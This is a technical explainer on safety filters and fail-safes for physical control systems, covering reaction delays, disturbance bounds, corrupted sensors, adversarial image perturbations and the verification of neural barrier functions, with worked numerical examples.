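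Al-Eryani's mathematics doesn't use the requirement either. To test whether the fail-safe can stop the system from crossing the edge of the safe set, the paper compares the fail-safe's limit with the drift at that edge. If deviations in a network grow by 8% a step and overload begins at a deviation of 1, the fail-safe must be able to remove 0.08 a step. The learned controller's limit doesn't appear in this test. The safety proof relies only on the nested sets and on the fail-safe's ability to keep the system inside the recoverable set.

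The claim is closer to the truth if the untrusted controller keeps pushing after the takeover, for example through an actuator that the switch doesn't disconnect. Its push then counts toward the erosion rate. With a push of 2, the recoverable set shrinks from 6 to 2, and with a push of 4 it is empty. The hazard also persisted after the takeover in one of Al-Eryani's simulations. Attackers added real traffic to the network, so the monitor read the true load. The monitor switched correctly in both cases tested, but the fail-safe kept the network safe only with 2 extra sessions per period and was too weak with 5.

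### Time budgets for cars and industrial plant

The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 m/s, can slow by 4 m/s² against the worst push, and needs 50 m to stop. Suppose the brakes respond after 0.5 seconds, and an untrusted controller accelerates the car at 3 m/s² in the meantime. The car covers 10.4 m during the delay and reaches 21.5 m/s, from which it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The total stopping distance is therefore about 68 m. More than 40% of the 18 m increase comes from the extra speed, so adding only the distance travelled during the delay to the original 50 m would underestimate the total.

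Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars that researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses the same arithmetic for one car following another. The minimum gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The following car has speed v, response time ρ, worst acceleration a during that time and guaranteed braking b afterwards. The car in front has speed w and brakes at no more than B. With a stationary car in front and b = 4 m/s², the formula gives the same 68 m. If the car in front is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap falls to 43 m, because that car also needs some distance to stop.

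Functional-safety standards express the limit as a time. In the process industries, the process safety time is the time between a failure and the harmful event that would follow if no protection acted. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval in much the same way. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

Both intervals end at the harmful event, so they overstate how long the fail-safe can wait before acting. From x = 0 in the scalar system, the worst combined push from the untrusted controller and the hazard causes harm after 1.96 seconds, but the fail-safe must take effect within 1.39 seconds, after which recovery is no longer possible.

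### When the hazard briefly outruns the fail-safe

During a reaction delay, the fail-safe restores nothing, so the margin has to absorb the loss. The margin can also absorb a short burst in which the hazard erodes it faster than the fail-safe restores it. If a hazard erodes the margin at 5 units a second for 2 seconds while the fail-safe restores 3 units a second, the margin shrinks by 4 units. If the hazard then slows to 1 unit a second, the margin recovers at 2 units a second and regains the 4 units in 2 seconds.

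A system with a margin of 5 survives any number of these bursts if 2 quiet seconds follow each one. With only 1 quiet second between them, the first burst leaves a margin of 1, the pause raises it to 3, and the next burst exhausts it. A long quiet period beforehand doesn't help, because the margin can't rise above its maximum.

The general condition limits the net loss over every interval. If the system starts with its full margin H and the fail-safe always works at full strength, the margin never becomes negative as long as

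∫(E − R) dt ≤ H

over every interval, whenever it starts and ends. Rate dominance at all times satisfies this for any H, because the integral is then never positive. Badr and Al Maruf's result for hijacked subsystems, described earlier, adds up losses in a similar way.

This simple sum works only when the rates don't depend on the state. In the scalar system, a hazard of 5 that lasts 2 seconds moves the state from 0 to 3.4 with the fail-safe at full strength. The same burst would move it from 3 to 11.6, because the drift grows with distance. If the hazard then returns to 1, the system can recover only if x was at most 0.94 when the burst began.

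### Sampling and adversarial agents

Sampling adds to the delay, because a digital fail-safe can't respond between readings. In *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, Usevitch and Panagou (2021) work out how much extra margin this requires when several machines share a safety condition and some of them try to break it. In their model, an adversarial machine chooses the permitted action that erodes the shared margin fastest, and the other machines must restore it quickly enough to compensate.

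They add an allowance η to the control barrier condition, so that at each reading

R − E ≥ η − α(h).

The allowance is the sum of two terms. The first covers disturbances, and the second is the greatest distance the state can move in one sampling period multiplied by a bound on how quickly the terms in the condition change with the state. If the normal machines' actions meet the stricter condition at one reading, the original condition holds until the next reading, whatever permitted actions the adversaries choose.

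The tank with α(h) = 0.5h has an inlet of up to 3 litres a second and a drain of up to 5. Its volume changes by at most 5 litres a second, so it can change by 1 litre between readings taken every 0.2 seconds. The allowance is therefore 0.5 litres a second, and a full tank needs a drain setting of 3.5 instead of 3. If the period exceeds 0.8 seconds, a full tank needs more than the drain can provide, and the proof no longer applies. The tank would still be safe, because a drain that removes at least 3 litres a second prevents an overflow however long the operator waits between readings. The method is cautious because it assumes the worst rate of change at every state.

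The machines' clocks need not agree. Usevitch and Panagou let each sampling period vary by up to δ and calculate the allowance for the longest possible period. They also prove a result for machines that apply their full restoring effort throughout a band near the edge. This result requires R to exceed E by η at the edge itself, so it does not cover a fail-safe that only just matches the hazard.

Usevitch and Panagou assume that the normal machines already know which ones are adversarial. In practice, the time needed to identify the adversaries would count as decision delay. The first result also requires a suitable action to exist at every reading, and they describe finding general conditions for this as an open problem.

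### Slow actuators

An actuator usually builds up force gradually, so treating its lag as dead time, in which nothing happens, can be too pessimistic. In *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) treat the actuator as a second, faster system that follows the controller's commands. The engineer designs the controller as if the actuator responded instantly, but with some surplus of restoration over erosion. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that a set of starting conditions remains safe if the actuator is fast enough. This set is smaller for slower actuators, and making the actuator faster can bring it as close as desired to the safe set for an instant response.

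In the scalar system, let the applied push z approach each command exponentially with time constant T, covering about 63% of the remaining gap every T seconds. At the takeover, z is still 2 and the fail-safe commands −4. The state then never passes 6 if it starts at or below

6 − 6T/(1 + 0.5T).

For T = 0.5 seconds the limit is 3.6, slightly better than the 3.35 for a dead time of the same length. For T = 1 second it is 2, compared with 1.28. The limit also depends on the actuator's position at the takeover. With T = 0.5 seconds and the actuator at rest, the fail-safe can recover the system from 4.4. A monitor that measures only x must be set for the worst actuator position, so it switches earlier than necessary.

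Di Gregorio and colleagues simulated a two-jointed robot arm that had to swing half a turn past five obstacles. They varied the inductance of its motors, which delays the build-up of current, over values corresponding to time constants of about 2 to 58 milliseconds. The arm stayed within its limits when the inductance was low and violated them when it was high, although the controller had a built-in surplus in both cases.

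The same theorem also covers delay from an unfinished calculation, which can have the same mathematical form as actuator lag. In another simulation, a six-jointed arm used a safety filter that improved its answer step by step while the arm moved. The arm avoided all the obstacles when the calculation ran fast enough. However, the theorem requires the lagging part to start responding immediately, so an engineer has to account for dead time separately.

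### Recovery deadlines

A fail-safe may need to bring the system well back from the edge within a fixed time, for example before another burst can arrive. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing designs for Simplex fail-safes ensure eventual recovery but set no deadline. They turn the deadline into a rate by requiring the fail-safe to reduce a Lyapunov function, the energy-like measure of deviation described earlier, by at least a fixed fraction at each step. If a system takes a reading every 50 milliseconds and has to cut its deviation to 2% of its initial value within 2 seconds, it has 40 steps. The deviation must then shrink by about 9% per step and the energy, which is proportional to its square, by about 18%.

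Their method searches for the largest region in which a fail-safe can keep the system while meeting this rate. It also uses fail-safes with different sampling periods and switches among them to save processor time.

A deadline makes the trigger stricter. Suppose the scalar system's fail-safe must bring the state back to 2 within 2 seconds of taking over, against the full hazard. It can do this only if the state is at 4.53 or less when it takes over. With a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds and an untrusted push of 2, the deadline lowers the trigger from 3.35 to 2.20.

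### Measured delay on a robot

Jäger and colleagues timed their monitor over 81,749 decisions. A decision took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, while the control period was 50 milliseconds. The slowest decision took 147 times as long as the average, so the average is a poor estimate of the worst case. The longest time observed in a test isn't a proven upper limit, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

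Decision time was a small part of the problem. In simulations that used the same equations as the design, the monitor only had to predict one control period ahead. The researchers made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way for 3 seconds, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from its path. They then tried a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, and then the real robot. The table shows the largest deviations on circular paths, where the limit was 1 m.

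| Prediction horizon | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

On the real robot, only the 0.75-second horizon, about 180 times as long as the slowest decision, kept every configuration within the limit. The horizon had to make up for effects that the design equations left out. Jäger and colleagues suggest that a better model could include wheel slip, actuator latency and limits on acceleration. They found the horizon by trial, so the evidence for the real robot's safety comes from these tests rather than the proof.

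They also drove the robot on an urban track using a neural network they had trained to imitate a human driver. With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m. The fail-safe intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This was a mild test, since the network drove well most of the time.

Recovery times matched the design less closely than the deviations did. The offline analysis accepts a starting state only if the robot can reach the region around the path within 3.5 seconds. On the tightest real circle, with the 0.75-second horizon, one fail-safe stayed in control for 12.7 seconds on average. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in those runs, so it was safe throughout, but a system that relied on recovery within 3.5 seconds would have missed that deadline.

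## What happens when the hazard bound or the measurements are wrong?

Every guarantee so far assumes a bound on the hazard and a correct reading of the state. If the hazard exceeds its bound, the system may go slightly past the edge of the protected set, or the fail-safe may be unable to bring it back. Which happens depends on how much spare strength the fail-safe has outside the set.

### A small breach

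The tank's operator draws a warning line some way below the brim and lets h be the free capacity below that line. The operator assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres a second and uses α(h) = 2h, so near the line the drain removes 3 − 2h litres a second. If the true inflow is 3.5, the margin changes at

dh/dt = (3 − 2h) − 3.5 = −2h − 0.5.

The margin falls until h = −0.25, where the drain removes 3.5 litres a second and matches the true inflow. The water therefore never rises more than a quarter of a litre above the line.

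The same reasoning works for any filter of this kind. If the hazard erodes the margin by up to δ a second more than the designer allowed for, then dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ. Solving this gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) − (δ/α)(1 − e^(−αt)),

so a system that starts inside the set never breaches its edge by more than δ/α. A larger α makes the breach smaller, but it also makes the filter intervene later.

The formula holds only while the fail-safe can deliver the action the filter commands outside the set. A drain that removes at most 3 litres a second can just match the assumed inflow, but at an inflow of 3.5 litres a second the water rises by half a litre every second until the tank overflows. The usual drain, which removes up to 5 litres a second, keeps the breach small for any inflow up to 5. For an inflow of 5.5, the formula gives a breach of 1.25 litres, but the drain reaches full flow when the water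 is 1 litre above the line, and the water keeps rising.

### States lost for good

In the scalar system dx/dt = 0.5x + u + d, the recoverable set ends at |x| = 6 if the hazard is at most 1. If the hazard can reach 1.5, the set ends at (4 − 1.5)/0.5 = 5. A filter that still assumes a maximum of 1 lets the system go out to 6. From x = 5.5, with the fail-safe at full strength against the full hazard, the state drifts outwards and passes 10 after 4.6 seconds. The system might recover if the hazard weakened, but the fail-safe has no control over that.

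With α = 2 and δ = 0.5, the formula for a small breach would put the worst state at 6.25. The formula fails here because holding the state at 6 against the assumed hazard already takes the fail-safe's full strength. If the designer had set the edge at 4, the same error would have carried the state only to 4.25, where the fail-safe needs a push of 3.625. Any edge up to 4.75 would have worked. The designer therefore has to choose between using the whole recoverable set and leaving room for a mistake in the bound.

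The braking car has the same problem. If the push against its brakes is 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s², a car that starts braking at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, hits it at 10 m/s.

### Input-to-state safety

In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) define the small breach in general terms. A set is input-to-state safe if the system always stays in a slightly larger set, whose extra size depends on the strength of the disturbance and shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. For the tank, the extra size is δ/α. The definition covers disturbances only up to some limit. Kolathaya and Ames consider a version without a limit less interesting, because it would allow states far outside the safe set when the disturbance is large.

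A controller that is safe without disturbances may lack this property. In their example, dx/dt = −x + x²u and x must not exceed 2. The controller u = 0 is safe without disturbances, because the drift term −x lowers x from 2. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows without limit from 2, because the disturbance adds x² to dx/dt while the drift subtracts only x.

Their remedy adds a push proportional to how strongly the input affects the margin, which here means u = −x². This guarantees that x never exceeds 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. It needs a strong actuator, because at x = 2 the control pushes at 4 against a disturbance of 1.

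*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) multiplies this extra push by 1/ε, where the designer chooses ε. For a disturbance of size w, the breach is then at most εw²/(4α). In the paper's example, which has two state variables and α = 1, a disturbance of up to 3 repeatedly drives the uncorrected system out of its safe set. Setting ε to 1 limits the breach to 2.25, and setting it to 0.1 limits it to 0.225. But the extra push acts even when there is no danger. Without a disturbance, the uncorrected system settles 1 unit inside the edge, while the system with ε = 0.1 settles 11 units inside.

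Alan and colleagues' tunable version lets ε grow with the margin, so the correction is strong near the edge and weak farther in. They use it to design a cruise controller for a heavy truck. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the fixed version to humanoid robots. Alan and colleagues' theorems place no limit on the control, so a designer still has to check that the actuator can supply the correction, as the scalar system shows.

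Even a bounded breach of the safety margin can be large enough to cause harm. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, therefore protect two boundaries at once. In their example, these are a line 2 m from a wall, which an object should not cross, and the wall itself. If the object is already 1 m past the line and closing at 7 m/s, an ordinary barrier filter with the gains they list lets it hit the wall. Their filter adds a term that acts like a stiffening spring, with a push that grows without limit as the object nears the wall. The example again assumes unlimited acceleration. When braking is limited, the second boundary needs its own comparison of R and E.

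### Where a bound can come from

The most dependable bounds are physical. An inlet pipe can carry only so much water, and a hijacked motor can produce only its rated torque. Such a bound holds whatever the opponent knows, as long as the opponent can act only through that pipe or motor. But designing for these limits makes a controller cautious. Wang and colleagues, in their work on disturbance rejection, note that worst-case designs keep a system far from its boundary and that a large bound can leave the filter with no permitted action.

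A fail-safe can avoid some of this drawback by waiting for evidence of an attack. In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) consider a machine in which an attacker can set some actuators to any value in their range. The remaining actuators must be strong enough to keep the margin from shrinking when it is near zero, whatever values the attacker chooses. If they are, the machine can run its ordinary controller until an alarm sounds.

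The alarm depends on how fast the margin falls. A computer estimates this from two readings taken τ seconds apart, and the estimate can be wrong by up to ητ/2, where η is a bound on the margin's second derivative. The alarm allows for this error and for unmodelled dynamics up to a known bound. Garg and colleagues prove that, if the state readings are correct, the alarm never misses an attack that could push the system out of the safe set, though it may sound when there is no attack. An attacker who knows the rule gains little, because a margin that falls slowly enough to avoid the alarm doesn't reach zero.

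A disturbance observer estimates the hazard by comparing the system's actual motion with the motion its model predicts. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) divides the bound on its error into a transient part, which decays exponentially, and a steady-state part. In the simplest case, an observer that corrects its error at a rate l and tracks a hazard that changes by at most ω a second has an error of at most

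|e(0)|e^(−lt) + ω/l.

Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes 3 seconds to open fully, so the inflow changes by at most 1 litre per second every second. With l = 10, the steady error is at most 0.1 litres per second. Even if the first estimate is wrong by 3, the total error is about 0.12 after half a second. When the inflow is 1 litre per second, a full tank then needs a drain setting of only 1.12 instead of 3.

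The weak point is ω, the bound on how fast the disturbance can change. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) assumes that the disturbance varies slowly and that this bound is known, but Wang and colleagues object that wind gusts usually don't meet this assumption. If a burst pipe raises the inflow from 0 to 3 at once, the estimate is still 0.4 too low after 0.2 seconds. An opponent who watches the estimator can change the disturbance when an error would do the most damage. The observer's bound holds against such an opponent only if ω is a physical limit, such as the speed of the valve.

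Other methods learn the hazard's size from data while the system runs. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) lists several, including Gaussian processes, which fit a function to past measurements and attach an uncertainty to each prediction. A designer can turn this uncertainty into a confidence set, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. The probability is meaningful if the data represent what will happen next. This holds for a vehicle's mass, which an opponent can't change by reacting, but not for the opponent's own behaviour, since the opponent can behave mildly while the estimator is learning. Cosner cautions that using machine learning to reduce uncertainty may sacrifice the formal guarantee.

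Wang and colleagues propose a filter that replaces the hazard bound with a term that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, so that the correction eventually exceeds any disturbance. Their definition lets the control be as large as necessary. In the scalar system, a fail-safe can't push harder than 4, so the filter would require more control than the fail-safe can supply.

Estimates are still useful alongside a physical bound. Forward invariance depends on what happens near the edge of the safe set, so a filter can use its estimate well inside the set and the physical worst case close to the edge. The system then runs freely most of the time, and an opponent who corrupts the estimate can only bring the system sooner to the region where the filter does not use it.

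In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the guarantees of safety filters on humanoid robots also require safety parameters that are set correctly for the task and surroundings, and that attackers can exploit wrong settings.

### Readings an attacker can write

A monitor that misreads the state can fail even when the hazard bound is right. If the error is small and bounded, the monitor can compensate by acting earlier. In the scalar system, if the sensor is accurate to within 0.5, the last safe reading drops from 6 to 5.5, before any allowance for delay. Acting earlier doesn't work against an attacker who writes the readings, because the attacker can choose an error of any size.

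Redundant sensors can compensate for a limited number of corrupted ones. If one of three gauges on the tank is corrupted, the two uncorrupted gauges agree and outvote it. With only two gauges, the operator can see that they disagree but can't tell which is wrong. Tolerating q corrupted gauges requires 2q + 1 gauges, so that one remains after any 2q are removed.

Sensors in a larger system measure different things, but a model can relate their readings. When a cell in a mobile-phone network sheds load, the load moves to neighbouring cells, so a series of readings from one cell gives information about others. A set of sensors is enough to determine the system's state if only one state fits their readings over time.

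Al-Eryani extends the counting rule to such systems for a monitor that takes control from the untrusted controller only after the state has left the trigger set. Without measurement noise or reaction delay, this monitor keeps the system safe against q corrupted channels if and only if the safety-relevant output can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. The safety-relevant output is whatever the safety condition refers to, such as the load in one cell of a mobile network, and it can be easier to determine than the full state. The "only if" half also assumes that the untrusted controller can drive the system into the states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish.

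The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author at the company NeuroBazar. Its "if" direction applies an established theorem about estimating states from corrupted sensors, but the complete result and the numbers below have less independent support. The model is a linear approximation of a network in which the set of corrupted channels stays fixed over time.

### How many corrupted channels a network can tolerate

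Al-Eryani's test network has six cells in a ring and eight measurement channels. Six of the channels come from handset reports, which an attacker with enough phones could influence, and the other two are counters inside the base station. The monitor tolerates one corrupted channel if the condition requires all six cells, or three of them, to stay below their overload limits. It tolerates two if the condition covers only one cell, or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if the condition covers only the total load. The conditions that tolerate more corrupted channels guarantee less, since the total load can be acceptable while a single cell is overloaded.

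Trusted sensors make a larger difference. Suppose the monitor is designed to assume that only handset channels can be corrupt. With two trusted counters it still tolerates only one corrupted channel, but with three it tolerates six, which is every handset channel in the network, because the three counters determine the whole state by themselves. If the same three-counter monitor allowed for corruption in any channel, it would tolerate only two corrupted channels.

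The position of the counters also matters. This ring could tolerate two corrupted channels when its two counters were adjacent, but one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns against generalizing from this result, because it could be reversed on another network. Across 32 networks of three kinds, restricting the condition to total load raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels in 78% of cases, and restricting it to single cells raised it in 56%. Neither restriction helped on networks arranged as a one-way chain.

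An engineer who calculates these numbers from a fitted model can badly overestimate them. For the ring, an error of about 0.14% in the fitted dynamics raised the calculated tolerance from one channel to three. The exact test checks only whether the remaining readings differ at all between two states, and a tiny modelling error can make identical readings differ by an amount far too small to measure. Al-Eryani therefore counts a difference only if it exceeds a stated minimum, which restored the correct answer of one.

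### Safety at the price of availability

When too many channels are corrupt, several states fit the readings, and some may be safe while others are not. A monitor that picks one of them can pick wrongly. A more conservative monitor switches to the fail-safe as soon as any state that fits the readings lies outside the trigger set. It does not miss a dangerous state, because the true state is always among those that fit. However, it may interrupt the main controller when nothing is wrong, and if the readings barely narrow down the state, the fail-safe stays in control permanently.

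Al-Eryani calculates when the main controller can run without such interruptions if the noise is bounded. Let v be the bound on the noise, and let γ measure how strongly the readings respond to a change in the safety-relevant output after the worst 2q channels are removed. The states that fit the readings can then differ in that output by at most 2v/γ. This spread must fit within the gap between the region where the main controller normally works and the edge of the trigger set. On the test network, γ is 0.913 and the gap is 0.1. A noise bound of 0.03 gives a spread of 0.066, which fits, while a bound of 0.1 gives 0.219, which doesn't.

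An attacker who can actually move the system can make the fail-safe take over at will, even with the most careful monitor, by driving the state to the edge of the trigger set. The system stays safe if the fail-safe is strong enough, but the attacker decides when the main controller can operate.

Under the counting rule, a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises can tolerate no corrupted channels, because an attacker can reach all of them. Al-Eryani tested a score that rates each of five agents by how well its reports fit what the others expect. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but when the agents reasoned correctly from corrupted readings, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe set.

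### GUARDIAN: carrying the uncertainty into the filter

Al-Eryani's attacker can change a few channels by any amount. If a machine steers by camera, an attacker can instead change every pixel slightly, so that the neural network estimating position from the image gets it badly wrong. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) built a safety filter for this case.

The filter starts from a bound on how far the attacker can change each element of the observation. At every step, a verification tool calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the neural network's state estimate for any observation within that bound. The filter widens these limits by the network's error on clean observations, which engineers measure after training. The widened limits form a box of states that contains the true state.

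The filter then uses a value function V, computed with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs method, that is non-negative exactly on the recoverable set. It passes the main controller's action if V stays non-negative after the next step for every state in the box and every admissible disturbance. Otherwise it applies the action with the best worst-case outcome.

Rober and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the recoverable set stays there under two assumptions. First, nearby states close to the edge of the set must share a control direction that is safe for all of them. Second, the box must be small enough that one such direction is safe for every state in it that needs correction. For example, an aircraft near the left side of a runway should steer right, even if its exact position is uncertain. If the box stretches from one side of the runway to the other, no single direction is safe for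 every position in it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the filter has to check the second while it runs.

The filter can protect the system even when some states in the box are already past recovery. In the proof, the true state is recoverable, and full control in the shared direction does at least as much for it as the action that would have saved it.

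The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a neural network that estimated its position from 8-by-16-pixel images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. The runway extended 10 m to either side of the centre line. The aircraft left it without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. At one point the box reached beyond the safe region, and the filter commanded a full right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the observations, and all stayed on the runway. Each decision took about 0.032 seconds, within the control period of 0.1 seconds.

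In another test, a vehicle located itself by measuring its distances from four landmarks, with an error of up to 0.05 in each measurement. The researchers ran 20 trajectories for each of two landmark layouts. An ordinary reachability filter let some trajectories leave the safe region, while GUARDIAN kept them all inside. One layout gave poorer information in certain places, where the boxes grew and GUARDIAN became more cautious. A filter with one fixed error allowance would have to be that cautious everywhere.

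Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters that allow for measurement error, using a system with one state variable. With an error of 0.1, one of the three let the system cross the safety limit, and the other two were more cautious than GUARDIAN. With an error of 0.2, one sometimes had no permitted action, and the other two could guarantee only that the system would stay within an enlarged version of the safe set, much as input-to-state safety does. GUARDIAN kept the system within its limits at both error levels. The comparison somewhat favours GUARDIAN because the other filters were not designed to handle deliberate attacks, as Rober and colleagues acknowledge.

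The grid solver limits the method to a few state variables. The proof covers only a single control input, though the landmark test avoided this second limit by treating the two directions of motion separately. All the results come from simulations. The guarantee also depends on the assumed strength of the attack, which has no physical basis like the width of a pipe. An attacker who places an object on the runway could change some pixels by far more than 0.021, and the box might then no longer contain the aircraft's true position.

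## Can a neural network supply the safety margin?

A neural network can replace GUARDIAN's grid solver and represent a margin over many more state variables, because it stores a fixed number of weights instead of a value for every grid point. But training alone can't show that the margin is valid.

### What the training loss measures

A neural barrier function is a network that takes the state x and outputs a margin h(x). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the output breaks the conditions for a valid margin. A typical loss adds up three averages over sampled states:

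- max(0, −h), over states that the designer labels safe
- max(0, h), over states that the designer labels unsafe
- max(0, E − R − α(h)), over states where h is positive or zero

The last term is the amount by which the rate condition fails. Without the first term, a network could reach zero loss by giving every state a negative margin.

Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning*, point out that a loss of this kind does not reward a large protected set, so the result can be overly cautious. They instead train a neural value function to minimize the error that remains when its output is put into a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, whose exact solution describes the whole recoverable set. At the edge of that set, the filter may permit only one control, and a small error in the network can leave it with none, so they add the rate term back. By construction,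 the network outputs the margin to actual harm minus a nonnegative quantity, so the protected set never contains a harmful state, whatever the weights. The rate condition still depends on training, and the loss accounts for control limits but not for a hazard.

A network can reach a low training loss and still include unrecoverable states in the protected set. The recoverable set of the scalar system dx/dt = 0.5x + u + d ends at |x| = 6. Suppose training produces h = 7 − |x|, and the filter uses α(h) = h. The rate condition fails only where |x| is between 6.67 and 7, which is 5% of the protected set, and it fails by at most 0.5. The average squared violation over the set is about 0.004, low enough to suggest that training succeeded. But the fail-safe cannot recover any state where |x| is between 6 and 7, which is 14% of the set. Between 6 and 6.67, the rate condition holds only because it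 allows the margin to fall, and the margin keeps falling until the condition fails.

Even a loss of zero means only that the condition holds at the sampled states. To prove that it also holds between them, an engineer needs a bound on how fast the condition can change and samples close enough together for that bound to cover the gaps. Sampling that closely brings back the grid that the network was meant to avoid.

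### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z, so each neuron is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, h = w·x + b. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, each with a constant gradient w. A network with 64 neurons could in principle have 2⁶⁴ pieces, but forward invariance depends only on those that meet the edge, h = 0.

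The scalar system's correct margin is a ReLU network with two neurons:

h = 6 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network has one piece for positive x, where h = 6 − x, and one for negative x, where h = 6 + x. At the edge, |x| = 6, both R and E are 4, so the network passes the check. If training produced 6.2 instead of 6, the edge would lie at |x| = 6.2, where E is 4.1. The network would fail the check, which would return x = 6.2 as a counterexample.

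Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, do this for larger networks in three steps. The algorithm first picks a state with a positive margin and another with a negative one, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it is very short. It then uses bounds on each neuron's input to identify which neurons are on or off near that segment. Finally, it tries both settings for any neurons still undecided until it finds a piece that the edge crosses.

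From there, the algorithm follows the edge. For each side of the piece, it solves a small linear problem to check whether the edge passes through that side. If so, it adds the neighbouring piece and repeats the test there, until it finds no new pieces. Ren and colleagues prove that this finds every relevant piece if the edge is connected. In the scalar example the edge is two separate points, so a search starting at 6 would never reach −6.

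The last step checks the rate condition on every piece. Ren and colleagues consider systems with no control input or hazard, so the condition is w·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. If f is linear, the check is a linear program and can be solved exactly. Otherwise, an optimiser first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. Its proofs are valid, but it works to a numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may not be real.

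An engineer would apply the same check to a fail-safe by comparing R with E on each piece. This is simple when every input has fixed upper and lower bounds, because the best control and the worst hazard lie at the ends of their ranges. But checking each piece separately may not be enough where pieces meet, because neighbouring pieces can require conflicting actions, just as two separate limits can.

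The table shows the four systems that Ren and colleagues tested.

| System | State variables | Largest two-layer network | Networks checked | Found invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 neurons | 7 | 2 |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 6 | 1 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 4 | 2 |

Seven of the 24 networks were not valid certificates, and most of these were among the larger networks for their system, so extra capacity did not make the certificates more reliable. The method determined whether each network was valid, but its running time rises steeply with network size. For the four-variable system, widening a single layer from 16 neurons to 48 made the check about 1,000 times slower. The slowest check, on the largest six-variable network, took about 8,000 times as long as the fastest.

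The earlier method from *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) verified only five of the same 24 networks. Where ten pieces meet at a point, it examines all 1,023 combinations of them, whereas Ren and colleagues examine at most the ten pieces. The earlier method also cannot prove a network invalid. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduced the computation needed by adding a training term that favours networks with fewer pieces along the edge.

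### Bounding the gradient over whole regions

Another approach, called branch and bound, avoids listing pieces and also works for smooth networks. A verifier divides the state space into regions and calculates upper and lower bounds on the margin and its gradient over each region. If the worst combination of these bounds satisfies the rate condition, the region passes. If even the best combination violates it at a state inside the protected set, the network is invalid. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and repeats the check with tighter bounds.

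Suppose a network for the scalar system has a gradient between −1.1 and −0.9 for x between 4 and 7. From 4 to 5, full control against the worst hazard moves the state inwards at 0.5 a second or faster, so the margin rises by at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 a second and the region passes. From 5 to 7, the state may move inwards or outwards at up to 0.5 a second. Because this result is unclear, the verifier splits the region at 6. The part below 6 passes. The part above 6 is acceptable only if the margin is negative there, which puts those states outside the protected set.

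In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues use bounds that are linear functions of the state, which are tighter than constant ones. They compute these bounds layer by layer, first for the network's output and then for its gradient. They bound the system's dynamics similarly and combine the results into one linear test per region. The regions are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the verifier splits each undecided one along its longest edge. A graphics card can process many regions at once.

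Six networks were verified on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The largest had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons and took 145 seconds. Two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on those two and ran out of time on two others, including the largest.

Verification was hard mainly because of the system and how narrowly the network met the condition, rather than the network's size. The verifier has to split regions most where the condition barely holds. The slowest case took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, although its network also had just two layers of 64 neurons. The number of state variables also matters, because halving the width of every region in each dimension multiplies the number of regions by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

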